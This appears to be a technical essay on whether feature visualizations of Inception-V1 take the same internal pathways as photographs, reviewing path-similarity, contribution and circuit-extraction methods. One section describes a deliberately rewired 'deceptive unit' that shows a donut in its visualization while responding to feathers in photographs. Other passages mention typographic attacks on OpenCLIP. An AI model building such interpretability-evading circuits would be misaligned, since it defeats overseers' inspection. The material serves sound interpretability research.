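A shaded band extends one standard deviation above and below the curve, after smoothing over five layers. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as a rough visual guide to the spread of the scores and caution that it does not indicate statistical significance. The band in *Feature Accentuation* shows the standard deviation across its 50 classes, which is more useful for judging whether a result depends on which classes were sampled.

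## What the comparison found in Inception-V1

In roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, activations for photographs of a class are hardly more similar to those for visualizations of that class than to those for photographs of unrelated classes. For example, Geirhos and colleagues report that in many early and middle layers, activations for cat photographs are as similar to those for photographs of flowers, airplanes or pizza as to those for visualizations of the cat class. In the last third of the layers, the similarity between photographs and visualizations of the same class rises.

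They publish the similarities as plots rather than numbers, and "two thirds" (about 92 of the 138 layers and sub-layers) is their reading of a smoothed curve. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity give the same result, so it is unlikely to be caused only by weakly active units changing places in the ranking. *Feature Accentuation* also reports low similarity for standard visualizations in this network.

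### Textures, patterns and parts

Similarity is low in the layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert associate with edges, textures and patterns, and in layers they associate with parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a visualization whose edges and colors differ from those in photographs, but not one that fails to activate the units for parts such as paws, so they regard the mismatch in the middle and higher layers as the serious one.

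The result is puzzling because people can often see the right textures and parts in a visualization. Perhaps the layers respond to something other than what people see. Or perhaps the visualization activates the units for fur and paws, but so many other units behave differently that the overall correlation stays low. Path similarity compares whole activation vectors, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The labels "textures" and "parts" don't help decide between them either, since researchers chose those labels partly by looking at feature visualizations.

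The rise in similarity in the last third of the network is weaker evidence for shared pathways than it may seem. A class unit's score is a weighted sum of the last activation vector before it, and activation maximization pushes that vector toward the unit's weights. Training has a similar effect on the vectors that photographs of the class produce. If two vectors each have a correlation of 0.5 with the weights and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So some similarity near the output follows from the shared target, regardless of which earlier units produced the activation.

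Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the comparison that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". In a conference poster about the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend the technique for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. The quoted conclusion is too broad for an experiment that used one network. The results support the narrower claim that the standard visualizations of Inception-V1's class units are a poor guide to the activations that photographs produce in most of its layers.

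A visualization method could pass the check and still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process that image much like the photographs, so it would pass, but it could mislead people into thinking the unit detects cows.

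### Are the visualizations merely unfamiliar?

The low similarity might instead come from distribution shift, a difference in statistics between the test images and the training images. Visualizations are unlike photographs, and the network may respond unusually to any image unlike those in its training set. If so, the low similarity has little to do with optimization finding special pathways.

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network with six convolutional layers to tell visualizations from photographs. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly, which gives an idea of how different the two kinds of image are. The visualizations came from 15 points along each optimization run, so they included unfinished images as well as final ones.

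The paper also includes controls with two other datasets, added after a reviewer raised the question of distribution shift. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") contains only photographs of things outside those classes and is meant to test whether a network can detect unfamiliar input.

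For each dataset, they recalculated the same-class and different-class baselines, then plotted the original similarity between visualizations and ImageNet photographs on the new scale. If ordinary distribution shift explained the result, photographs of the same class in these datasets should also have had much less similar activations, which would have raised the visualizations' normalized score.

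In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether distribution shift plays no role or the shift from photographs to visualizations is much larger than the shift from ImageNet to NINCO. The second explanation is plausible because even a photograph of an unfamiliar object has the lighting, edges and colors of a photograph.

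### Comparisons within and across kinds of image

The controls also have a design gap because they compare photographs with others from the same dataset, whereas the main comparison is between photographs and synthetic images. Two NINCO photographs can be equally unfamiliar to the network and still have similar activations, because they share whatever distinguishes photographs from other images.

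An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a photograph's activation vector in some layer has three unrelated parts. A general part, the same for all photographs, accounts for 20% of the variance, a class part accounts for 10%, and the details of the individual photograph account for the other 70%. Suppose also that a visualization has exactly the same class part as photographs of its class, but its general part has a correlation of only 0.5 with theirs.

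| Images compared | From the general part | From the class part | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, same class | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Two photographs, different classes | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Visualization and photograph, same class | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Visualization and photograph, different classes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The normalized path similarity, calculated from the first three rows, is (0.20 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0. By this measure, the visualization appears no better than a photograph of an unrelated object, even though it reproduces everything specific to its class. Replacing the ImageNet baselines with NINCO baselines would not reveal the problem, because NINCO photographs also share a general part.

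The fourth row, which compares visualizations with photographs of other classes, would show this. The similarity between visualizations and photographs falls by 0.10 when the classes differ, exactly as much as it does between two photographs. A score based on these two differences would be 1. The normalized score doesn't use the fourth row's average, but calculating it requires no new images. Ten classes, each with about 35 usable photographs and ten visualizations, provide about 31,500 mismatched pairs. At three correlations per second, using every 50th pair would take about eight hours for all 138 layers.

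If visualizations were as similar to photographs of other classes as to photographs of their own class, the original conclusion would be much stronger. If they were clearly more similar to photographs of their own class, the mismatch would lie at least partly in features common to all photographs. The visualizations would still produce unnatural activations, but they could help show what separates one class from another.

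A matched control would compare two kinds of image without using optimization. For example, researchers could compare sketches and photographs of crocodiles in every layer. Sketches are unlike the training photographs, but nobody has adjusted them to excite the crocodile unit. If sketches also scored near 0 in the first two thirds of the network, such low scores would not be unique to optimized images. If they scored much higher, unfamiliarity alone would be a less convincing explanation for the low scores of visualizations.

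Sketches lack the dense textures of visualizations, so a second control could use unoptimized textures, such as an image tiled with small patches from a crocodile photograph. ImageNet-V2 allows a weaker version of this test because it has the same classes as ImageNet, so researchers can compare photographs across the two sets. NINCO can't be used this way because it has no matching classes.

### What happens with drawings

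The closest existing experiment used a different network and measure. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) gave VGG-16 photographs of 42 objects, along with line drawings and rougher sketches of the same objects that an artist made for the study. The network correctly named 79% of the photographs, but only 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. People correctly named 97% of the photographs, 96% of the drawings and 90% of the sketches.

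Within each kind of image, the researchers calculated how much the network's activations differed between every pair of objects, which gave 861 values per layer. They then compared these values between kinds of image. The values for photographs and drawings became more similar up to the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, which shrink its maps, and then much less similar toward the output. The similarity between photographs and sketches rose and fell in the same way but was lower, with almost no agreement in the second-to-last layer. A network with random weights showed a similar increase in the early and middle layers, so the architecture accounts for part of that increase.

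Drawings show nearly the reverse of the profile for visualizations, which start out dissimilar to photographs and become more similar near the output. Unfamiliar images therefore do not always produce the pattern that Geirhos and colleagues found. The two profiles may differ because drawings keep an object's outline but lose its texture, whereas visualizations tend to have rich texture that doesn't form a whole object. Singer and colleagues found some support for the importance of texture. A version of VGG-16 whose training made texture less informative classified 50% of the drawings correctly and showed a smaller late drop in similarity.

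However, their measure can be high even when two images activate different units. Suppose photographs of a dog, a wolf and a chair activate one set of units, and drawings of the same objects activate an entirely separate set. If the dog and wolf are close together and the chair is far away within each set, the two lists of differences agree perfectly, but path similarity would be low.

Two other results from Singer and colleagues suggest that something like this happens. From the third pooling layer on, drawings and sketches formed a joint cluster apart from the photographs. They also trained a simple classifier to separate human-made from natural objects using the activations. Trained on photographs, it did no better than chance on drawings, although a classifier trained on drawings worked on sketches. Sketches might therefore have low path similarity in the middle of the network too.

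It would be practical to test this with ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the ten in the Inception-V1 experiment. Singer and colleagues used it to retrain the later layers of VGG-16. But Geirhos and colleagues excluded misclassified photographs, and applying the same rule to drawings might leave only a handful per class.

### Other candidate causes

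Visualizations often repeat one motif across the whole image, and a network can classify an object correctly even when its layout is very disordered. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports that VGG-19 still classified objects well after the experimenters scrambled their parts. When they kept the overall shape but changed the local contours, the right label was not among the network's top five for any object. Scattered motifs can therefore produce the right class score while activating earlier units in unusual positions.

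Repeating a feature across a visualization can lower its path similarity, depending on how much the feature's position varies between photographs. In a hypothetical layer with two channels, one for crocodile skin and one for aircraft metal, each channel has four positions. A crocodile photograph activates the skin channel at one position, and a visualization activates it at all four. The correlation between their activation vectors is 0.38. If the crocodile is in the same place in every photograph, the visualization gets a normalized score of 0.46. If it is equally likely to be in any of the four places, the photographs correlate so weakly with each other that the visualization scores 1.8.

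Repetition therefore lowers the score only when photographs of a class share a layout. The effect grows with the size of the map. With 100 positions instead of four, and the object always in the same position, the score falls to 0.08. But small features rarely occupy the same position across photographs, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole result. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much repetition contributes.

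Color and spatial frequency could also matter, particularly in the early layers, which respond to edges and color contrasts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe random transformations as pushing an image toward the statistics of natural images, but this does not guarantee a close match. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that a constraint that perfectly matches the structure of natural images is hard to find, so researchers have to use proxies.

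Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO) is one such proxy. It fixes the strength of each wave in the image at the average for ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall. If unnatural frequencies were the main problem, this should help a lot.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report mixed results in *VITAL*. They made three visualizations for each ImageNet class in five networks and checked how often the network assigned the image to the intended class. The images in the first column come from the Fourier method without fixed wave strengths. ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are large vision transformers.

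| Network | Fourier method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 29.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% | 9.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Fixing the wave strengths helped in four of the five networks, but most of the images still failed. This evidence is indirect because classification reveals little about earlier layers, and average wave strengths are only one aspect of the statistics of natural images. The settings also differed from the 2017 recipe. At each step the program optimized a random crop, typically about a quarter of the image's size, which may itself encourage repeated motifs. Still, the results show that a high score for one class doesn't ensure that the network chooses that class. Anyone who repeats the pathway comparison should record how the network classifies each visualization and each photograph.

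Another possible cause is that visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, as Geirhos and colleagues observe. Doubling every activation in a layer changes none of the three measures, so stronger activations would lower the similarity only if they also changed the pattern across units, for example by pushing some units past their ReLU threshold while others stay at zero.

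Visualizations don't always produce extreme activations. For 90 units in the middle of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's response to Fourier visualizations with its responses to the 50 photographs that activated it most. On average, the visualization produced the stronger response in only about 31% of these comparisons.

Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap in a ResNet-50 trained on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool, a method called adversarial training. For some units, a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualizations. Yet the small detector network, trained on Inception-V1's visualizations, still identified the ResNet-50's visualizations with 99.19% accuracy. Running the pathway comparison on this ResNet-50 would help separate the effect of strong activations from the effect of unnatural appearance. A simpler test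 would be to stop the optimization in Inception-V1 once the class unit reaches its usual activation for photographs.

### How far the result reaches

The comparison tested class units for ten classes in one network from 2014, using visualizations made with one method. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. An optimizer might find fewer unusual pathways in a network that has less superposition or has learned to ignore small changes to its input. Vision transformers can exchange information between distant image patches from the first layer, so position and layout may affect them differently.

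The mismatch could be smaller for hidden units, because an image optimized for a unit in the fifth layer only has to pass through the layers before it, so its pathway has fewer layers in which to diverge. But it could also be larger, because the optimizer has no class label to guide it and a hidden unit may have several natural pathways.

Experiments with people give a little indirect evidence about the pathways. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that participants performed reasonably well with visualizations of units in most layers of an Inception network, though natural images usually helped more. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different pathways may explain this advantage. This is possible, but they measured pathways for class units, while the participants saw visualizations of units inside the network.

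As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the comparison in another network, such as a vision transformer or an adversarially trained network, or on hidden units. *Feature Accentuation* repeated it with more classes, but again studied class units in the same network.

The closest evidence from other networks comes from Görgün and colleagues, who mapped activations in the second-to-last layer. In ResNet-50, photographs of five dog breeds formed five separate clusters, while the standard visualizations of all five breeds fell together at a single point away from the photographs. The researchers describe a similar trend in other architectures. They made the maps with t-SNE, which preserves which images are neighbors better than the distances between them, so the maps do not show how large the gap is. The maps also cover only one layer, close to the output, where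 the similarity in Inception-V1 had already risen.

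## Other ways to compare pathways, and what activations alone miss

Path similarity compares how active each unit is on two images. It ignores the weights between those units and the target, so a unit that drives the target counts no more than one that has no effect on it. Similar activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to share a pathway.

### Active units and contributing units

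Suppose four earlier units feed a target unit with weights (0, 0, 1, 1). The first two have no effect on the target, however active they are. Each of the four images below gives the target an activation of 2.

| Image | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 8, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (9, 8, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| 3 | (9, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 9, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

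Images 1 and 2 have a rank correlation of 0.8 but share no contributing unit. Images 3 and 4 have a rank correlation of about −0.39, although the same unit supplies all of the target's activation in both. Pearson's correlation (0.93 for the first pair and −0.48 for the second) and cosine similarity (0.97 and 0.05) do no better.

Comparing contributions gives the right answer. One way to measure the overlap between two images is to express each unit's contribution as a share of the target's activation, take the smaller of the two images' shares for each unit, and add these up. The overlap is 0 for images 1 and 2, and 1 for images 3 and 4. In the earlier two-route example, the target gets 90% of its activation from *a* on the photograph and 20% on the visualization, so the overlap is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Real units also receive negative contributions, which would need a separate comparison.

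Both kinds of error could affect the result in Inception-V1. Similarity is low in the first two thirds of the network, but the units that respond differently there might matter little to the class score, as with images 3 and 4. In that case, the conclusion that photographs and visualizations take different pathways would be too strong.

The higher similarity in the last third might resemble that between images 1 and 2. Geirhos and colleagues note that this similarity does not mean the activations result from the same paths. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so real discrepancies are probably less extreme than in the example, but activations alone can't show how large they are.

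Geirhos and colleagues also built a case in which the pathways differ completely. They rewired Inception-V1 so that, for example, a unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut. The circuit relies on a detector whose output e is 1 for photographs and 0 for visualizations. If d and g are the activations of the existing donut and feather units, two new units in effect compute

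m₁ = ReLU(d − ke) and m₂ = ReLU(g − k(1 − e)),

where k is a large constant. The deceptive unit adds m₁ and m₂. On a photograph m₁ is zero, so only the feather unit has any influence. On a visualization m₂ is zero, and only the donut unit does. In a photograph of a donut, the donut unit is highly active but contributes nothing.

Researchers could use such a network to check a pathway measure before applying it to an ordinary one. They already know that photographs and visualizations reach the deceptive unit through different middle units, so a sound measure should show that difference.

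### Scoring each unit's contribution

The most direct way to measure a unit's contribution is to set its activation to zero and record how much the target's activation changes. This requires a separate run of the network for each unit, so Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, approximate the change with the product of activation and derivative. Dreyer and colleagues used the same product to separate the meanings of a unit, but they calculated it only for the previous layer, while Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues calculate it for every layer.

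Deleting one unit at a time gives misleading results when units work together. Suppose the target computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5) and p and q are both 1. The target's activation is 0.5, and deleting either unit reduces it to zero, so the two effects add up to 1.0, twice the actual activation. If the target instead computes p + q but cannot exceed 1, deleting either unit changes nothing, so both units seem to contribute nothing.

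The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, solves this by averaging a unit's effect over all the combinations of other units that could be present. It gives each unit 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A real network has far too many combinations to compute, so Khakzar and colleagues approximate the value. They raise a unit's activation from zero to its actual level in 50 steps, average the derivative over those steps, and multiply the average by the activation. The scores in a layer then add up to the difference between the target's actual activation and its activation with that layer set to zero.

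Relevance propagation works backward from a target unit, giving every earlier unit and pixel a relevance score for a particular image. In its simplest form, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a target with an activation of 2.0 gets 1.5 from one unit and 0.5 from another, those units receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5, which they divide among their own inputs in the same way. The total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer.

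Versions of this rule differ in how they treat negative contributions. Khakzar and colleagues warn that one version and several related methods have produced the same explanation of an image even after researchers randomized the network's weights. Researchers can't use a score to identify a pathway through the weights if the score barely depends on them.

Any of these scores could replace activations in the comparison of photographs with visualizations, using the same images and two baselines. The scores need no approximation at the layer just before the class units, because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

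### Extracting a path from the network

Some methods select a small set of units that matter for one image instead of scoring every unit. *Distillation guided routing*, from 2018, attaches an adjustable gate to every channel and multiplies the channel's output by the gate's value. For each image, it adjusts the gates to keep the network's output nearly unchanged while minimizing the sum of the gate values. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes the resulting list of values, one per channel, as the image's critical data routing path.

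Khakzar and colleagues found a problem with this approach. A small set of units can preserve the output without being the set that originally produced it. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(p − q) is inactive when p is 1 and q is 2. Removing q raises the unit's activation to 1, so it can then contribute to the output even though it didn't originally.

To show how many originally inactive units a selected pathway can contain, Khakzar and colleagues designed a removal procedure that deliberately favors keeping inactive units. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping a tenth of the network's units, and about 69% of those had originally been inactive. When all gates started at 1, as in the 2018 method, the figure was still about 8%. They recommend keeping the units with the largest contributions instead, since an inactive unit always has a contribution of zero.

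Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, use contributions to trace a path backward from the predicted class unit. At each unit, they keep the fewest inputs whose contributions add up to at least half of its value before the ReLU. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they keep the first two, because 4 alone is less than 5, half the total. They repeat this for every unit they kept, until they reach the image. The result is a list of active units and the connections between them.

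Their method can also easily combine images into a path for a whole class, by taking the union of the paths for all its correctly classified training images. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths for two different digits have an average Jaccard overlap (the number of connections in both paths divided by the number in at least one) of about 0.5. The overlap is 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike, and averages about 0.35 between 1 and the other digits.

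An image may have more than one good path through a network. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a six-layer network on small photographs and extracted two almost equally good paths for one picture of a deer. Each path contained a different channel that responded to deer heads. Two images could therefore seem to take different pathways just because the extraction method selected different duplicate channels for them.

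To reduce this problem, Cao and colleagues extract the paths of several images one after another and penalize differences between the paths. Any differences that remain are more credible, but overlap is less informative because the penalty encourages it.

### Adversarial and ordinary images

Researchers have mostly used path extraction to compare ordinary photographs with adversarial images. The results are relevant to visualizations because optimization produces both adversarial images and visualizations.

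Qiu and colleagues measured how much of an image's path lies within the path for its predicted class. In LeNet, nearly all ordinary test images scored 1. Most adversarial images scored lower because they used some connections that were not in the path of any correctly classified training image of the predicted class. Adversarial images also scored lower than ordinary images in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The largest differences were in the middle of the network, where convolutional layers give way to fully connected layers.

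They then built a detector that combines these scores across layers. They fitted it on 10% of the adversarial examples and tested it on the rest. They report its AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Network | Images compared with ordinary ones | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Adversarial, any wrong class | 0.92–0.95 |
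| AlexNet | Adversarial, any wrong class | mostly 0.85–0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, any wrong class | mostly 0.88–0.89 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial, chosen class | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | Unrecognizable images | 0.91 |

The last row is the most relevant to feature visualization, since unrecognizable images don't start from a photograph of something else. For ordinary adversarial images, the detector gets an additional clue from tracing the path to the class with the second-highest score, which is often the true class of the original photograph. Unrecognizable images have no true class, but the detector still worked well on them.

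Using more than the last three layers of AlexNet hardly improved detection for most attacks. So contributions can differ clearly near the output, where activations for photographs and visualizations become more similar in Inception-V1. This is a good reason to measure contributions in those layers before treating similar activations as evidence of a shared path. It doesn't show that visualizations take unusual routes there, because the two results come from different networks and different images.

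Cao and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern in ResNet-101. They compared the path of each adversarial image with the paths of the original photograph and of photographs from the class the network wrongly chose. They expected the adversarial path to leave the original's path and merge with the other class's path. They counted an image as an example only if its path shifted steadily away from the original's and toward the other class's over the last eight layers.

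Across 100 classes, the pattern met this strict definition in only about 4% of comparisons with the most similar photograph from the wrongly chosen class, versus about 1% for paths from the 2018 method. The evaluation also has no group of ordinary images, so it can't show how distinctive the pattern is.

Cao and colleagues also describe an altered image of a panda that the network misclassified as a monkey. An expert traced the error to two causes. The image no longer activated a channel for black-and-white boundaries, so later units failed to detect the panda's ear. Noise in one corner also activated a channel for animal eyes, which led later units to detect a monkey's face. Part of the late pathway was the same as for real monkeys, but an unnatural pattern had activated it. A visualization could likewise activate a class unit through the usual late units but an unusual set of early ones.

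Lyu and colleagues found less evidence of such merging in VGG-16. They traced pathways forward from each pixel and summarized each image as 5,696 numbers, one for each channel in 18 layers. By this measure, adversarial images that the network assigned to a class were farther from photographs of that class than unaltered photographs of another class were. Visualizations gave a similar result in the early and middle layers of Inception-V1.

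However, their procedure adds 1 to every filter weight before tracing the pathways. Trained filter weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the result probably depends more on which units are active than on how strongly they are connected. This makes it weaker evidence about contributions than Qiu and colleagues' result.

### Circuits found by removing connections

A unit can pass useful information to one later unit and irrelevant information to another, so a list of units does not fully describe a pathway. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections that matter in vision transformers. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads, which move information between image patches, and its MLP blocks, which process each patch separately.

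Their method takes photographs from one class and copies in which an image-editing program has replaced the object with background. For each connection, it replaces the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the edited copy. If the class score hardly changes, the method permanently removes the connection from the circuit. The output is the connections that remain.

The researchers then checked whether a circuit alone could preserve the network's behavior. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy on their class. Related classes had more similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers.

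Repeated runs for the same class produced circuits that only partly overlapped. The researchers extracted 20 circuits for each class, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. The Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share about 75% to 89% of their connections. Overall, 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable.

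Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since several partly different circuits can produce the same behavior. The search also contributes because it removes connections one at a time, so a small difference early on can affect many later decisions. Using more photographs made the circuits more consistent, which suggests that some of the variation came from the samples.

This variation affects any comparison with visualizations. If two runs on photographs overlap by 0.7, an overlap of 0.65 between a photograph circuit and a visualization circuit would be little evidence of separate pathways, while an overlap of 0.2 would be much stronger. The scale could use the same baselines as normalized path similarity, with repeated runs for one class at the top and runs for different classes at the bottom.

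Applying the method to visualizations would also require a suitable edited copy of each one. Removing the crocodile from a photograph leaves a riverbank, but a crocodile visualization has no clear background. A visualization of another class might work instead, but the circuit would then reflect the difference between two synthetic images. Researchers would have to use the same kind of replacement for photographs to keep the comparison fair.

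### Optimized prompts in language models

A similar question arises with text. Researchers can optimize a prompt so that a language model gives the right answer more often, and the optimized prompt may look like nonsense to a person. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied whether language models process such prompts the same way as ordinary ones.

The experiments used two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, and questions about facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote some of the prompts, and a program generated others by using gradients to choose five words or word fragments from the model's vocabulary. A third type consisted of five optimized vectors that did not correspond to any words. The optimized prompts produced more correct answers in both models.

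| Prompt type | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Optimized words and fragments | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Optimized vectors | 54.9% | 58.0% |

Kervadec and colleagues then compared which units were active in the models' feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was positive for more than 20% of the places or other subjects they inserted into the prompt. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between two prompts' active units on a scale from 0 to 100.

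The overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A simple classifier could tell any two types apart from the activations in any layer, even on tasks it had not been trained on. The overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger model, so the gap might shrink further in even larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

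In the text experiment, as in the Inception-V1 experiment, natural and optimized inputs lead to similar outputs but activate different units. The text experiment has the advantage that its optimized inputs perform the task well. Many visualizations don't lead an image classifier to choose the intended class, so some of their unusual activations may simply reflect this failure.

The overlap measure still counts all active units equally, so a unit with a tiny positive value counts as much as one that determines the answer. Kervadec and colleagues' data suggest that this matters. In OPT-350m, pairs of human-written prompts with higher overlap tended to give the same answers more often, with a correlation of 0.66. When human-written prompts were compared with optimized vectors, the correlation was −0.04. The two types may reach the same answers by separate routes, or the overlap may mostly reflect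 units that respond to the form of the prompt and have little influence on the answer.

Another analysis supports separate pathways, at least for some units. Kervadec and colleagues selected units that were typical of one type of prompt and to which the model's top prediction was particularly sensitive. In OPT-350m, they found 14 such units for human-written prompts, 4 for optimized words and 58 for optimized vectors. The units for human-written prompts mostly responded to ordinary words, while those for optimized vectors mostly responded to punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters. But selecting units this way guaranteed that they would differ between prompt types, and the analysis does not show how much of the model's answer depended on them.

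Training seems to create the routes that optimized prompts use. The researchers also optimized prompts for untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, and those made of words nearly always had 0% accuracy. They suggest that the routes are unforeseen side effects of training on natural text. This fits the idea that ordinary training can leave working connections that natural inputs rarely use.

The experiment lacks a control for unfamiliarity, such as scrambled versions of the human-written prompts, which would be unnatural but not optimized. If the scrambled prompts' active units overlapped with those of normal prompts as little as the optimized prompts' units do, the low overlap would have more to do with strange wording than with optimization.

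### Disabling the circuit that photographs use

A more decisive test would damage the pathway that photographs use and measure whether a visualization still excites the target unit. For a crocodile unit, researchers would first score how much each earlier unit contributes on one set of crocodile photographs. They would then disable the largest contributors until the crocodile score on a second set fell, for example, 80% of the way to the average score for other photographs. Finally, they would run the existing visualizations through the damaged network.

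In the two-route example, disabling *a* would reduce the response to the photograph by 90%, but the response to the visualization by only 20%. If the two images shared a pathway, both responses would fall by about the same percentage. Percentages are more useful than absolute drops because visualizations often excite a unit more strongly. Deleting units in one layer at a time would give a curve that researchers could compare with the path similarity curve.

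Together, the two curves would distinguish the cases in the four-unit example. If activations in the middle of the network are dissimilar but disabling the photographs' units there reduces both scores equally, the dissimilarity would lie mainly in units that don't matter to the class. If activations near the output are similar but disabling the photographs' units there hardly reduces the visualization's score, the similarity is misleading.

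The test needs several controls. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen units with similar activity would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the network at all. Testing photographs of other classes would show whether the damage is specific to crocodiles. The researchers should also run the test in reverse, by disabling the units that matter most to the visualization. Setting a unit to zero can create unnatural activations, so replacing its value with its average on photographs of other classes may be better.

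Redundancy makes the results harder to interpret. If the network has two channels for crocodile skin, the second may take over when researchers disable the first. Khakzar and colleagues showed that damage can also activate units that were originally silent. Either effect could help a visualization keep its score even if it didn't use a separate pathway before the damage. Researchers could help rule this out by checking which units produce the remaining score and whether those units already contributed in the intact network.

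Researchers should also test the original visualization after disabling the units, rather than optimize a new one, because a new optimization would search for any remaining route to the crocodile unit. If it succeeded, it would show that the network has an alternative route, but not that the original visualization used it.

Geirhos and colleagues compared activations without disabling any units. In nearly the reverse of the proposed test, Khakzar and colleagues kept only the pathway for one photograph of figs and ran activation maximization on the remaining network. The full network had produced an image with general features of the fig class. When they kept only the units that contributed most to the response, the optimized image showed the figs from the photograph itself. Pathways selected by most of the removal methods produced nothing related to the photograph.

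The available routes can therefore change what a visualization shows. But the choice of units also carries information about the photograph. When the researchers kept all the units that the photograph activated, optimization recovered an image similar to the whole photograph. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the original visualization's score came through the photograph's pathway.

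Żukowska and colleagues come closer to disabling a circuit for one kind of input and testing the network on another. They studied attacks in which words written on a picture cause OpenCLIP to misclassify it. They extracted a circuit for the attack and weakened the text-related signals along its connections. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening the same number of connections outside the circuit reduced the success rate only once it had also severely reduced accuracy. The network therefore relied on partly separate connections for the written word and the pictured object.

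A second experiment shows why random controls are necessary. It measured how often the model matched harmless pictures with captions altered to include words for weapons or other dangers. Weakening the circuit for rifles reduced these errors from 11.7% to 4.9%, but weakening the same number of random connections also reduced them, to 8.8%. Without that comparison, about two fifths of the improvement would have been wrongly attributed to the rifle circuit.

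## Optimized images that are kept close to natural activations

The visualizations in the Inception-V1 comparison began as noise and could change in any way that raised the class score. Their unnatural activations might result from optimization itself, or only from optimization with this much freedom. Two newer methods restrict the optimizer by rewarding images whose activations stay close to those of photographs. Both produce more natural-looking pictures, but the reward also makes a good score harder to interpret.

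### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* describes a method that begins with a photograph x₀ and changes it to raise a unit's activation. The program looks for the wave coefficients

z* = arg max [ f(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ‖h(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ],

where h(x) is the activation vector of image x in one chosen layer and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is ordinary activation maximization. The second is a penalty on the distance between the image's activations and the photograph's, and λ sets its strength. At each step the program applies the same random crops and noise to both images, so these transformations alone cost nothing.

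The two-route unit, u = x₁ + 2x₂, shows what such a penalty does. Let the optimizer start at the typical photograph, (0.9, 0.05), with no limit on the length of the input. To keep the algebra simple, let the penalty be the squared distance between the inputs themselves, with λ = 5. The program then maximizes

x₁ + 2x₂ − 5[(x₁ − 0.9)² + (x₂ − 0.05)²].

The derivatives are zero where 10(x₁ − 0.9) = 1 and 10(x₂ − 0.05) = 2, so the optimization moves the image to (1.0, 0.25). The activation rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and two thirds of it still comes from the first route, which also produces most of the photograph's activation. If the penalties are weak enough, the second route contributes more than the first.

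| λ | Image | u | Share from the first route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.905, 0.06) | 1.025 | 88% |
| 5 | (1.0, 0.25) | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 | (1.4, 1.05) | 3.5 | 40% |
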